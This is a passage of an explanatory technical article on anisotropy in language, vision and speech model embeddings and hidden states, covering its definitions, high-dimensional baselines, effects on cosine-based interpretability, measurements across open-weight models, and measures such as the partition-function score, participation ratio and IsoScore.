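# Anisotropy of learned embedding and activation spaces: how directional concentration is measured and what it reveals about representations

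## What does it mean for learned vectors to be anisotropic?

A set of vectors is anisotropic when it is spread unevenly over the directions of the space it lies in. Neural networks represent words, images and sounds as vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the vectors in a trained network tend to cluster in some directions and leave others almost empty. Researchers have found this clustering in language, speech and vision models. They disagree about what causes it and whether it does any harm, and part of the disagreement is over what "anisotropic" means. Some authors apply the word to vectors that all point roughly the same way, some to vectors that vary along only a few directions, and some to vectors that cluster around the coordinate axes. A set of vectors can have any one of these properties without the other two.

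### Vectors, angles and covariance

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores a learned vector, the token embedding, which stays the same wherever the token occurs. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, looks up the embeddings of the input tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to the vector at each position. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state, or activation. It depends on context, so the word "bank" has one token embedding but different hidden states in different sentences.

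The dot product of two vectors x and y multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, x·y / (|x||y|), which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors and does not depend on their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Other quantities describe a whole cloud of vectors. The mean, μ, is their average. The covariance matrix, Σ, describes how they scatter around the mean. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show which coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of Σ, called principal components, are perpendicular directions along which the scatter is uncorrelated, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance along it. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance.

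### Isotropy and the departures from it

In the strict statistical sense, a set of vectors is isotropic when its mean is zero and its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity, Σ = σ²I, so that its variance is σ² in every direction. For example, spherically symmetric noise centred on the origin is isotropic.

Vectors can be anisotropic because of a common shift, in which their mean is far from the origin. Every vector then shares a component along the mean, and the angles between vectors are small. This is true even if the vectors are spread evenly around their mean, just as a distant swarm of gnats lies in one part of the sky however evenly the gnats fill the swarm. This arrangement is usually pictured as a "narrow cone".

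In variance concentration, the vectors may surround the origin, but most of their variance about the mean lies along a few principal components, so the cloud is shaped like a cigar or a pancake. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, illustrate this with a line, a disk and a ball in three-dimensional space, of which only the ball is isotropic.

In axis clustering, points are packed along certain directions, with few in between. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, compares them to dust gathered in certain corners of a dark room, where a rotating spotlight picks out more particles each time it points at one of those corners. The directions often follow a privileged basis, a set of directions that some part of the network or its training treats differently from all others. An activation function such as tanh privileges the coordinate axes because the network applies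 it to each coordinate separately.

There is no such obvious reason for the axes to matter in a transformer's hidden states. Rotating all the hidden states, and the weight matrices to match, would leave the model's function unchanged apart from a minor dependence in the normalisation step. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that the axes were special in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and larger for one with heavy tails. The coordinates of the hidden states had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same vectors. The angles between vectors and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix cannot reveal this effect on their own, because a rotation does not change them. A special direction also does not have to be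 a coordinate axis. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that the direction of the model's own prediction also organises the space around it.

A common shift, concentrated variance and axis clustering can each occur without the others. A round ball of vectors far from the origin has only a common shift. A long cigar centred on the origin has concentrated variance but no shift, and its average cosine is zero because every vector has an opposite. Axis clustering occurs alone when vectors of length √d in d dimensions are spread evenly across the coordinate axes, with half on the positive side of each axis and half on the negative. Their mean is zero and their covariance matrix is exactly the identity, so they pass the strict statistical test even though they occupy only 2d rays. Because that test checks only the mean and covariance, it is weaker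 than the everyday idea of isotropy, which Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, express as every direction being equally probable.

Trained models combine these properties in very different proportions. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured hidden states in 21 language models on the same sentences in ten languages. OPT-6.7B, an English-centred model from Meta, and Qwen3-8B, a multilingual one from Alibaba, were equally anisotropic by average cosine between random pairs, which was 0.99 in both. However, retaining 98% of the variance took 3,477 principal components for OPT and 2 for Qwen. Both models have 4,096 coordinates, and a perfectly even cloud would need about 4,014 components. OPT's hidden states therefore scatter fairly widely around a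 distant mean, while nearly all of Qwen's variance lies in a plane.

The same vectors can have more than one of these properties. In hidden states from GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of the mean vector ranged from −32.36 to 198.19. A shift like that lies largely along particular coordinate axes, so it is easy to mistake one property for another.

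Definitions of anisotropy differ in whether they count a shift of the mean. For Rudman and colleagues, isotropy is a property of the covariance matrix alone, so a score that changes when the mean moves does not measure it. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, define anisotropy as hidden states lying unexpectedly close to each other in angle, which a large shift can produce by itself. A spherical cloud of points far from the origin is therefore perfectly isotropic under the first definition and severely anisotropic under the second. The definition also affects how the same results are interpreted. Several teams have reported better scores on text-similarity tasks after subtracting the mean, and credited the gain to isotropy. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, reply that the gain probably has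 nothing to do with isotropy, since subtracting the mean does not change the covariance matrix. It is safest to use "anisotropy" for any departure from an even spread and to specify each time which departure is meant.

### What chance looks like in high dimensions

Whether vectors are unusually close in angle depends on how close random vectors are. Random vectors in two or three dimensions form a wide range of angles, but in several hundred dimensions almost any two are nearly perpendicular.

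Let u and v be independent random directions of length 1 in d dimensions. If we rotate the space so that v lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same mean, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has mean 0 because u and −u are equally likely, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. Its distribution approaches a normal distribution as d grows, and *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) derives the same limit for vectors whose coordinates are independent with zero mean and equal variance.

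The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036 when d = 768, the width of the smaller versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and 0.016 when d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. In 768 dimensions, that is five and a half standard deviations from zero, and two random directions reach it less than once in ten million draws, so chance cannot explain an average of 0.2 over thousands of randomly chosen pairs of learned vectors.

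The other departures from isotropy affect this baseline differently. If a centred cloud in 768 dimensions spreads evenly over only ten of them, its average cosine is still zero, but the standard deviation rises to 1/√10, or 0.32, the value for ten-dimensional space. Roughly one unrelated pair in seventeen then has a cosine above 0.5. The burr described above doesn't change the baseline. Two of its vectors have a cosine of 0 unless they share an axis, which happens once in 768 pairs and gives 1 or −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1/√768, the same as for even noise.

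### A cone that is a displaced ball

A worked example shows how little a narrow cone need imply about a cloud's shape. Take Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions with a variance of 1 in every coordinate. The expected squared length of a point is 768, and in so many dimensions actual lengths hardly stray from the square root of that, so the points form a thin shell of radius 27.7 around the origin. Now add one fixed vector μ, also of length 27.7, to every point. Two of the shifted points are x = μ + a and y = μ + b, where a and b are independent pieces of noise, and their dot product is

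x·y = |μ|² + μ·a + μ·b + a·b.

The last three terms average zero. Because random directions are nearly perpendicular, the three together typically come to about 48 in size, against roughly 768 for |μ|². The squared length of each point is close to |μ|² + dσ², where σ² is the variance per coordinate. The expected cosine is therefore approximately

|μ|² / (|μ|² + dσ²) = 768 / (768 + 768) = 0.5.

Two points typically lie 60 degrees apart, and nearly all pairs are within five degrees of that. The cosine between a point and the mean is about the square root of 0.5, so practically every point lies at about 45 degrees to μ. Seen from the origin, the cloud looks like a hollow cone. A proposition in *MoETTA* (2025) covers the same situation with a random shift. If a shared Gaussian vector is subtracted from two others of equal variance, the expected cosine between the results tends to one half as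 the dimension grows, whatever the variance.

The cloud is as round as it was before. Its covariance matrix is still the identity, and centring it, which means subtracting the mean from every vector, brings back the original ball and an average cosine of zero. Moving the same ball further out narrows the cone:

| Length of the shift | Expected cosine | Typical angle between two points | Typical angle to the mean |
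|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | no mean direction |
| 13.9 | 0.20 | 78° | 63° |
| 27.7 | 0.50 | 60° | 45° |
| 83.1 | 0.90 | 26° | 18° |
| 277 | 0.99 | 8° | 6° |

An average cosine of 0.99 is therefore compatible with a perfectly round cloud but does not establish one, as the comparison of OPT and Qwen shows. Centring is a useful first check. If the cloud was a displaced ball, centring removes all the unevenness, and some token embeddings come close to this case. If it was a displaced cigar, centring leaves a cigar, and only whitening, which also rescales every principal component to equal variance, makes the covariance even. If it was a burr whose covariance was already even, neither operation removes the spikes.

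### Why angles matter for interpretability

Many methods for interpreting a network's internal vectors treat the angle between two vectors as a sign of how much they have in common. For example, sparse autoencoders learn to write hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers match dictionary entries across layers by the cosine similarity between their directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examines this baseline. Search engines built on text embeddings rank documents in much the same way.

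Adding the same vector to every learned vector narrows the range of their cosine similarities. Suppose two vectors of equal length have a cosine of c. Adding a vector of the same length, perpendicular to both, changes their cosine to (1 + c)/2, so an unrelated pair moves from 0 to 0.5 and a related pair from 0.4 to 0.7. If the added vector is ten times as long, the two pairs end up at 0.990 and 0.994. Pairs mostly keep their order, but a rule such as "above 0.8 means similar" no longer separates related pairs from unrelated ones.

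Variance concentration causes a different problem, because a few directions determine the result of every comparison. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen ways of comparing vectors on nineteen text encoders, which he sorted by the share of variance in their most variable coordinate. On the ten encoders with well-spread variance, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation with the reference labels. On the other nine, it improved on cosine by 0.055. Cosine also has weaknesses that do not come from anisotropy. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that in some linear models, rescaling the learned coordinates can change the cosines between embeddings arbitrarily without changing any prediction.

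Anisotropy may also distort methods that compare cosines with each other. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), for example, looks for social bias by measuring whether one group of words lies closer than another to, say, pleasant terms. The difference would be unaffected if anisotropy raised every cosine by the same amount, but *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) points out that the distortion may differ between word groups and so exaggerate a real bias or hide it.

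Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its output, for instance to make its text happier. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, computed theirs by subtracting the hidden states for one member of a pair ("a person is sad") from those for the other ("a person is happy") and averaging the differences over 100 pairs. In the models they studied, text and image hidden states occupy separate regions, yet the steering vectors for many concepts point in similar directions in both. The closer the match, the better a vector from one medium worked in the other. Because the subtraction removes any component that all the hidden states share, a common shift cannot explain this agreement. Concentrated variance could still contribute, since differences between hidden states also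 tend to lie along the few directions in which the hidden states vary most.

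## Which models show the narrow cone, and how strongly?

The idea of a narrow cone dates from 2017, when most language software still gave each word a single fixed vector. A popular way to learn such vectors was skip-gram with negative sampling, part of Google's word2vec software. It learns a word vector for each word, which users keep, and a context vector, which they usually discard. For each pair of words that occur close together in the training text, it pulls the first word's word vector towards the second word's context vector. It also draws S other words at random, called negative samples, and pushes the first word's word vector away from their context vectors.

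Mimno and Thompson, in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, trained 50-dimensional skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia text. They drew 100 words from each of four frequency bands and took the dot product of each word vector with the mean of all 400. Every product was large and positive, for common and rare words alike. The context vectors had negative products with the same mean, so the two sets pointed in roughly opposite directions. GloVe, which also learns two sets of vectors but uses no negative samples, did not produce this pattern. Its common and rare words lay on opposite sides of the mean, and its context vectors behaved like its word vectors.

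The cause is how the algorithm weights its pulls and pushes. For a word vector w and a context vector c, the model estimates the probability that the pair is genuine as σ = 1/(1 + exp(−w·c)). A genuine pair pulls its vectors together with weight 1 − σ, and each of the S negative samples pushes its vectors apart with weight σ. Early in training all dot products are near zero, so every σ is about 0.5 and the pushes outweigh the pull by S to one. This drives the word vectors and context vectors into separate regions. Dot products between the two sets then turn negative, σ falls, and the pushes weaken until they balance the pulls. For the word "tuesday", with five negative samples per pair, the average pull settled at 0.693 and the average push at 0.138, about a fifth as much. When Mimno and Thompson raised S from 1 to 15, the word vectors' average dot product with their mean also rose. Ten random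 starting points gave indistinguishable results, and the number of coordinates had a much smaller effect than S.

This cone is a shift common to all the vectors, and it did little damage to the information in them. Subtracting the mean lowered the rank correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and raised it from 0.556 to 0.575 on another.

### ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

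Two years later, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) looked for the cone in models whose vectors depend on context. Ethayarajh compared ELMo, a recurrent network with two layers, with the 12-layer versions of two transformers, BERT, which reads a sentence in both directions, and GPT-2, which reads from left to right. He used text from sentence-similarity competitions, where the same words recur in different sentences, and kept only words that appeared in at least five contexts. At each layer, he estimated the average cosine from 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences.

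The average cosine similarity between random words was well above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which builds a vector from a word's spelling without using the surrounding words. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. Higher layers were also more anisotropic in the other models, with some exceptions, such as BERT's last layer, which was much less anisotropic than the one before it.

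Ethayarajh's main question was how far a word's vector changes with its context, and the cone complicated the answer. Suppose the vectors for "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, context hardly affects "dog". If random words average 0.99, the occurrences of "dog" are less alike than unrelated words are. He therefore subtracted a baseline, computed separately for each layer:

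adjusted self-similarity of a word = average cosine between its occurrences − average cosine between random occurrences.

After this adjustment, self-similarity fell in the higher layers of all three models, nearly to zero in GPT-2's last layer. The representations of words such as "the", "of" and "to" varied most across contexts, although these words hardly have separate senses. Ethayarajh inferred that the models do not assign each word one of a small number of sense representations, and that the variety of a word's contexts affects this variation more than the word's ambiguity does.

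A second measure compared the vectors of words in the same sentence. In ELMo, these vectors became more similar in higher layers. In BERT, they became less similar but stayed more similar than the vectors of random words. In GPT-2, they were no more similar than the vectors of random words.

He also calculated how much of the variance in a word's vectors lies along their first principal component. After subtracting a similar baseline, the average was below 5% in every layer of every model, and he concluded that a fixed vector would be a poor substitute for the contextual ones. This conclusion is less secure than the others. If vectors of similar length have an average cosine of 0.6, a single direction must account for at least 60% of their total squared length, yet he reports only about 30% for GPT-2 before any adjustment. The figures would be consistent if the calculation removed each word's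 mean first. In that case, the 5% does not measure how well the mean, which is the obvious choice of fixed vector, would replace the contextual ones.

Nearly all the contextual layers were more anisotropic than the input layers, so Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it. The skip-gram vectors show that a cone can also form without this step.

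### Hidden states in current models

High average cosines are still common in open-weight models. Outsiders can't measure them in closed models, because doing so requires access to the hidden states. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) needed a baseline like Ethayarajh's for *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, their study of questions that mix two languages. They averaged the hidden states over each question's tokens (mean pooling) and compared questions with unrelated answers.

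| Model | Developer | Average cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | Cohere | 0.79 | 37° |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Microsoft | 0.87 | 30° |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 0.87 | 29° |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Meta | 0.88 | 29° |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral | 0.89 | 28° |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 0.91 | 24° |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 0.91 | 24° |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 0.93 | 21° |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 0.94 | 20° |
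| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 0.98 | 12° |

Models that specialise in code give similar results. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, mean-pooled solutions to programming problems in eleven languages and compared 10,000 random pairs at every layer. The average cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama-7B, from 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 0.94 to 0.98 in StarEncoder, a much smaller model. They also divided the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors, which gave 0.85 to 0.99 for CodeLlama. The square of this ratio should equal the average cosine when all the vectors have the same length. The squares, 0.72 and 0.98, are close to the measured cosines of 0.74 and 0.97, so the high cosines reflect a shift common to all the vectors.

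Model size has no simple effect on anisotropy. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) found a correlation of −0.88 between the two across twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the table above, though, an 8-billion-parameter model has the lowest figure, and Qwen3.5 scores the same with 4 billion parameters as with 27 billion. Jeong's most extreme case was Google's Gemma-3 1B, at 0.997. The version further trained to follow instructions scored 0.982. That difference of 0.015 corresponds to a widening of the typical angle from about 4 degrees to 11.

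### The effect of pooling

Researchers find much lower figures when they compare single tokens. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) used only the last hidden state of each prompt and found an average cosine of around 0.2 between prompts in a Llama and a Mistral model, with little change from layer to layer. In a Pythia model, the average was around 0.8.

Pooling can account for much of the gap between 0.2 and the values near 0.9 in the table. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a shared vector and an independent part, as in the displaced ball. Averaging n of them leaves the shared vector intact but divides the expected squared length of the rest by n. An average cosine of c between single tokens then becomes

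nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

between pooled texts. With c = 0.2 and 20 tokens per text, this is 0.83. The real effect should be weaker, because tokens in the same text have more in common than the shared vector and their independent parts do not cancel so well. Nor does a high figure always depend on pooling. Holmström and colleagues compared individual hidden states and still found averages above 0.85 around the middle of every model they studied.

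Cosine similarity also depends on which tokens are paired. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* notes that Viswanathan and colleagues had earlier found cosines rising through Llama's layers. They compared tokens from the same prompt, which exchange information through attention and so can be expected to grow more alike.

The largest reported difference in anisotropy between two representations from the same network comes from Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that replaces attention with a fixed-size state updated at each token. A learned projection then turns the state into an output. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) gave the 130-million-parameter version ten sentences on unrelated subjects. The raw states at the ends of the sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree, while the mean-pooled outputs averaged 0.453, or 63 degrees.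 Wagh and Singh suspect that the matrix that writes new information into the state pushes it in much the same direction for every input, but they did not test this.

The raw states are extremely concentrated, but ten sentences are too few to show that the pooled outputs lie outside the narrow cone, because their average of 0.453 depends heavily on which sentences are chosen. On 1,500 sentence pairs from a standard similarity benchmark, the same pooled outputs averaged 0.9966, against 0.9992 for the raw states. The benchmark's paraphrases should raise the average, but it also contains unrelated pairs, and few of those can have low values when the average is so close to 1.

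Wagh and Singh also trained small classifiers on the raw states. One classifier, trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical, gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences, which they attribute to the nearly constant input. But another, trained on the same kind of state, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for pooled outputs. Since the two classes are about equally common in that test, the states must still differ in usable ways. At a cosine of 0.9999, the differences between states are small relative to the shared component, but they can still carry information.

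### Layers and languages

GPT-2's average cosine similarity rises steeply towards the last layer, but not all models follow this pattern. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that in Llama-family models it jumps in the second layer, falls, stays fairly stable through the middle layers and, in most versions, rises again towards the end. The paper also tested whether GPT-2's averages are higher because it processes text in only one direction. That explanation predicts lower cosines in a model that processes text in both directions, but a small Llama model adapted to do so had higher cosines than the one-directional original at every layer.

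In Gemma 3, the average cosine between random token pairs is high through most of the network and drops sharply at the end, making the last layer the least concentrated. Meyer and Buys (2026) report this in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, which compared 1,000 random token pairs per layer in nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using sentences in 30 languages. They suggest that Gemma's large vocabulary may require more distinct final vectors, or that its additional normalisation steps may play a part, but they tested neither idea.

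The average cosine also depended on the input language. In most layers of the Llama and Qwen models, it was higher for languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between the amount of text and the cosine was −0.95 in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.58 in the last layer of Qwen3 8B. Amharic did not fit the trend, probably because it was the only language in the set not written in Latin script and shared no tokens with the others. A single figure for a model therefore depends on the text used to measure it.

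### Token embeddings

Token embeddings usually show a much weaker common shift than hidden states. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, computed the cosine between every pair of token embeddings in thirteen older models. The average was 0.27 for GPT-2 and 0.06 for T5-base. Even versions of the same model sometimes differed widely. The smaller version of RoBERTa averaged 0.02 and the larger one 0.32. BERT-base averaged 0.14 in the version that preserves capital letters and 0.44 in the version that doesn't.

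For newer models there is a comparison by Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, which proposes replacing the learned embedding table with a fixed encoding of each token's spelling. Shravan reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model. The measure behind this claim is the length of the mean embedding, and the ranking changes completely when the measure is the average cosine:

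| Model | Developer | Length of mean embedding | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 21.99 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Hugging Face | 2.18 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Google | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The factor of 60 compares GPT-OSS with Llama and leaves out SmolLM2, the smallest model. With SmolLM2 included, the factor is 10. A more serious problem is that the length of the mean, unlike the cosine, depends on the scale of the embeddings. If the vectors within each model have similar lengths, the two columns imply that a typical vector has length about 98 in GPT-OSS and about 1 in Llama. GPT-OSS thus has much longer embeddings than Llama, but their directions are more evenly spread.

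Average cosine similarity is higher between hidden states than between token embeddings in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In GPT-2, it rises from 0.27 in the embedding table to about 0.6 in the middle layers and nearly 1 in the last. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is 0.13 between token embeddings, while Park and colleagues found a baseline of about 0.996 between mean-pooled hidden states. Pooling inflates the 0.996, and an embedding table counts rare and common tokens equally, whereas running text contains mostly common ones. But Ethayarajh used the same sample of words at every layer of GPT-2 and also found the input layer less concentrated than almost all the layers above it, so most of the shift in that model must arise inside the network.

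## How is anisotropy measured, and why do the measures disagree?

The average cosines in the last section measure a common shift. Measures of variance concentration are computed from the covariance matrix and can rank the same models in the opposite order. Parupudi reports both kinds of measure for two text encoders, E5-large and Mistral-7B. Random pairs of sentences have an average cosine of 0.70 in E5-large and 0.47 in Mistral-7B, so E5-large looks more anisotropic. But Mistral-7B looks more anisotropic on IsoScore, where 1 means that variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 means that it lies along a single line. It scores 0.004, compared with 0.118 for E5-large. Both results are correct because the two measures describe different properties of the embeddings.

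### Average cosine similarity

Researchers usually estimate the average cosine by drawing random pairs of vectors. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, define it as the mean over every possible pair, which sounds expensive but needs no pairs at all. Divide each of the n vectors by its length, and let ū be the mean of the resulting unit vectors. The squared length of ū is the sum of all n² dot products between unit vectors, divided by n². In n of these products a vector meets itself, which gives 1. The other n(n − 1) are the cosines between different vectors. Therefore

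|ū|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × average cosine.

With thousands of vectors the 1/n terms hardly matter, and the average cosine is simply the squared length of the mean unit vector.

The average cosine thus depends on the cloud only through ū, which is why a centred cigar scores the same as a centred ball. The average over random pairs is the squared length of ū, which is computed from the whole cloud, so it is as global a measure as IsoScore. Meyer and Buys describe cosine similarity as local and IsoScore as global, but "local" fits only a single cosine, which compares two vectors.

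The identity also lets us calculate how much each direction contributes to the average similarity, because |ū|² is the sum of the squared components of ū along any set of perpendicular axes. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) splits the average similarity within groups of texts along the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix, which is the covariance matrix without the mean subtracted. For embeddings from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, the first direction accounted for 99.9% of the average. After centring, the first direction still accounted for 56% and the next four for 29%, and both parts correlated with text length (0.84 and 0.83). A difference in average cosine between two collections may therefore mainly reflect text length.

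Sampling error is a smaller concern. Rudman and colleagues drew 250,000 pairs and found hidden states much less similar than earlier studies had. They suggested sampling noise as the reason, since some of those studies used only 1,000 pairs. But noise cannot explain a large gap. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1, and the mean of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. A difference in the choice of text or tokens is a more likely explanation.

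### The mean-norm ratio

Diera and colleagues divided the length of CodeLlama's mean vector by the average length of its vectors, and called the result the "mean-norm ratio." The square of this ratio matches the average cosine only if the vectors have similar lengths.

When vector lengths vary, the ratio and the average cosine can lead to opposite conclusions, because longer vectors have more weight in the ratio. Suppose 99% of vectors have length 1 and spread evenly in all directions, while the other 1% have length 100 and all point the same way. The ratio is 1/1.99, or 0.50, but the average cosine is 0.01², or 0.0001. If instead 99% of vectors have length 1 and point the same way, while 1% have length 99 and point the opposite way, the mean vector and the ratio are both zero, but the average cosine is 0.96. The average cosine is the relevant measure for methods that compare vectors by angle.

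### The partition-function score

An older measure comes from research on word vectors. Language models turn dot products into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, introduced the corresponding sum for a set of word vectors, called the partition function:

Z(c) = Σ exp(c·x).

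Here c is a test direction of length 1, and the sum runs over all vectors x in the set. If the vectors spread evenly, Z should be about the same for every c. Rudman and colleagues credit Mu, Bhat and Viswanath with turning this into a score in 2017. If W is the matrix whose rows are the vectors, the score is

I(W) = (smallest Z(c)) / (largest Z(c)),

which is 1 for an isotropic set and near 0 for a very uneven one. The score is still in use, for example in *SemPA* (2026), which presents a method for improving sentence embeddings.

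No formula gives the smallest and largest values of Z, and testing every direction is impossible, so researchers compute Z only at the eigenvectors of WᵀW or, as in *SemPA*, of the covariance matrix. Testing fewer directions can only raise the minimum and lower the maximum, so the estimated score is never below the true score.

For a Gaussian cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ, Z(c) is proportional to exp(c·μ + ½cᵀΣc), so the gap between the estimate and the true score is easy to calculate. If the cloud is spherical and centered away from the origin, the second term is the same in every direction. Z is then largest in the direction of the mean and smallest in the opposite direction, which gives a true score of exp(−2|μ|). The estimate uses the eigenvectors of WᵀW, one of which lies along the line of the mean while the others are perpendicular to it. It therefore compares Z in one direction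 along that line with Z in a perpendicular direction, rather than comparing the two opposite directions, and gives exp(−|μ|), the square root of the true score. With |μ| = 1, the true score is 0.14 and the estimate is 0.37.

The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the principal components only if the data are centred. Otherwise WᵀW/n = Σ + μμᵀ, and a large shift turns the first eigenvector towards the mean, so the score mostly reflects the shift. Using the covariance matrix Σ instead can make the score miss the shift, because the eigenvectors of Σ do not depend on the mean and may all lie far from it. For the same displaced ball in 768 dimensions, an arbitrary set of perpendicular directions gives an estimate of about 0.8.

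Centring removes these difficulties, but the score still depends on the absolute size of the variances, so rescaling the vectors changes it. For a centred Gaussian cloud, the score is exp(−(λ_max − λ_min)/2), where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If the vectors have length about 1, their variances add up to about 1, and the score is still about 0.95 when a single direction holds a tenth of that total. Multiplying every vector by ten makes each variance a hundred times larger and lowers the score to 0.007, although the shape of the cloud is the same. Rudman and colleagues reject an earlier claim that subtracting the mean makes the embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa isotropic, because the claim rested on this score, which is close to 1 for centred data. The formula supports their objection when the vectors are short, because small variances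 keep the score close to 1.

### Measures based on covariance eigenvalues

The remaining measures use only the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d of the covariance matrix, so adding the same vector to every embedding does not change them. Let pᵢ = λᵢ/Σⱼλⱼ be the share of the total variance along the i-th principal component.

The simplest measure is the top component's share of the variance, p₁, which ranges from 1/d to 1. Razzhigaev and colleagues computed it at each layer from batches of at least 4,096 centred hidden states, using text from Wikipedia. In models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, p₁ rose towards the middle layers and fell again towards the end. In BERT and similar models it varied much less between layers. Ethayarajh had found that GPT-2's average cosine was highest in the last layer, so the two measures give different answers about which part of the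 network is most anisotropic. Without centring, p₁ would measure both shift and spread. For the displaced ball in the first section with an average cosine of 0.5, it would be 0.50 instead of 1/768.

Other researchers count how many components it takes to reach a fixed share of the variance. The result can depend heavily on the threshold. In the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, Holmström and colleagues needed 20 components for 98% of the variance but only 2 for 90%. Their software never reports fewer than two components, so the figure of 2 for Qwen3-8B could mean that nearly all its variance lies in a plane or along a single line.

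The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = 1 / Σp².

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is k, so it acts as an effective number of directions. Because PR squares the eigenvalues, large ones have most of the influence. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) applies PR to an image encoder trained with a penalty, SIGReg, that pushes its 64-dimensional embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian. On 10,000 validation images, PR was 22.6 after 40 passes through the training data and about 40 after 200, well below the 64 that perfectly isotropic embeddings would have.

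The entropy-based effective rank is exp(−Σ p ln p). It also equals k for k equal eigenvalues, but small eigenvalues have more influence on it than on PR. Some versions replace the eigenvalues with the singular values of the centred data matrix, which are proportional to their square roots. Taking square roots narrows the gaps between large and small values and so raises the result, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. For any cloud, if both measures use eigenvalues,

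1/p₁ ≤ PR ≤ effective rank ≤ d.

### IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to follow the statistical definition of isotropy directly. The calculation compares the list of variances with the list an isotropic cloud would have:

1. Rotate the data so that the coordinate axes are the principal components, and take the variance along each axis. This gives a list λ of d numbers.
2. Rescale the list to length √d, which is the length of the list (1, 1, …, 1). Call the result λ̂.
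3. Measure the distance between λ̂ and (1, 1, …, 1), and divide it by the largest possible distance, √(2(d − √d)). The result is the isotropy defect, δ, which is 0 for an isotropic cloud and 1 for a line.
4. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions used, k = (d − δ²(d − √d))² / d.
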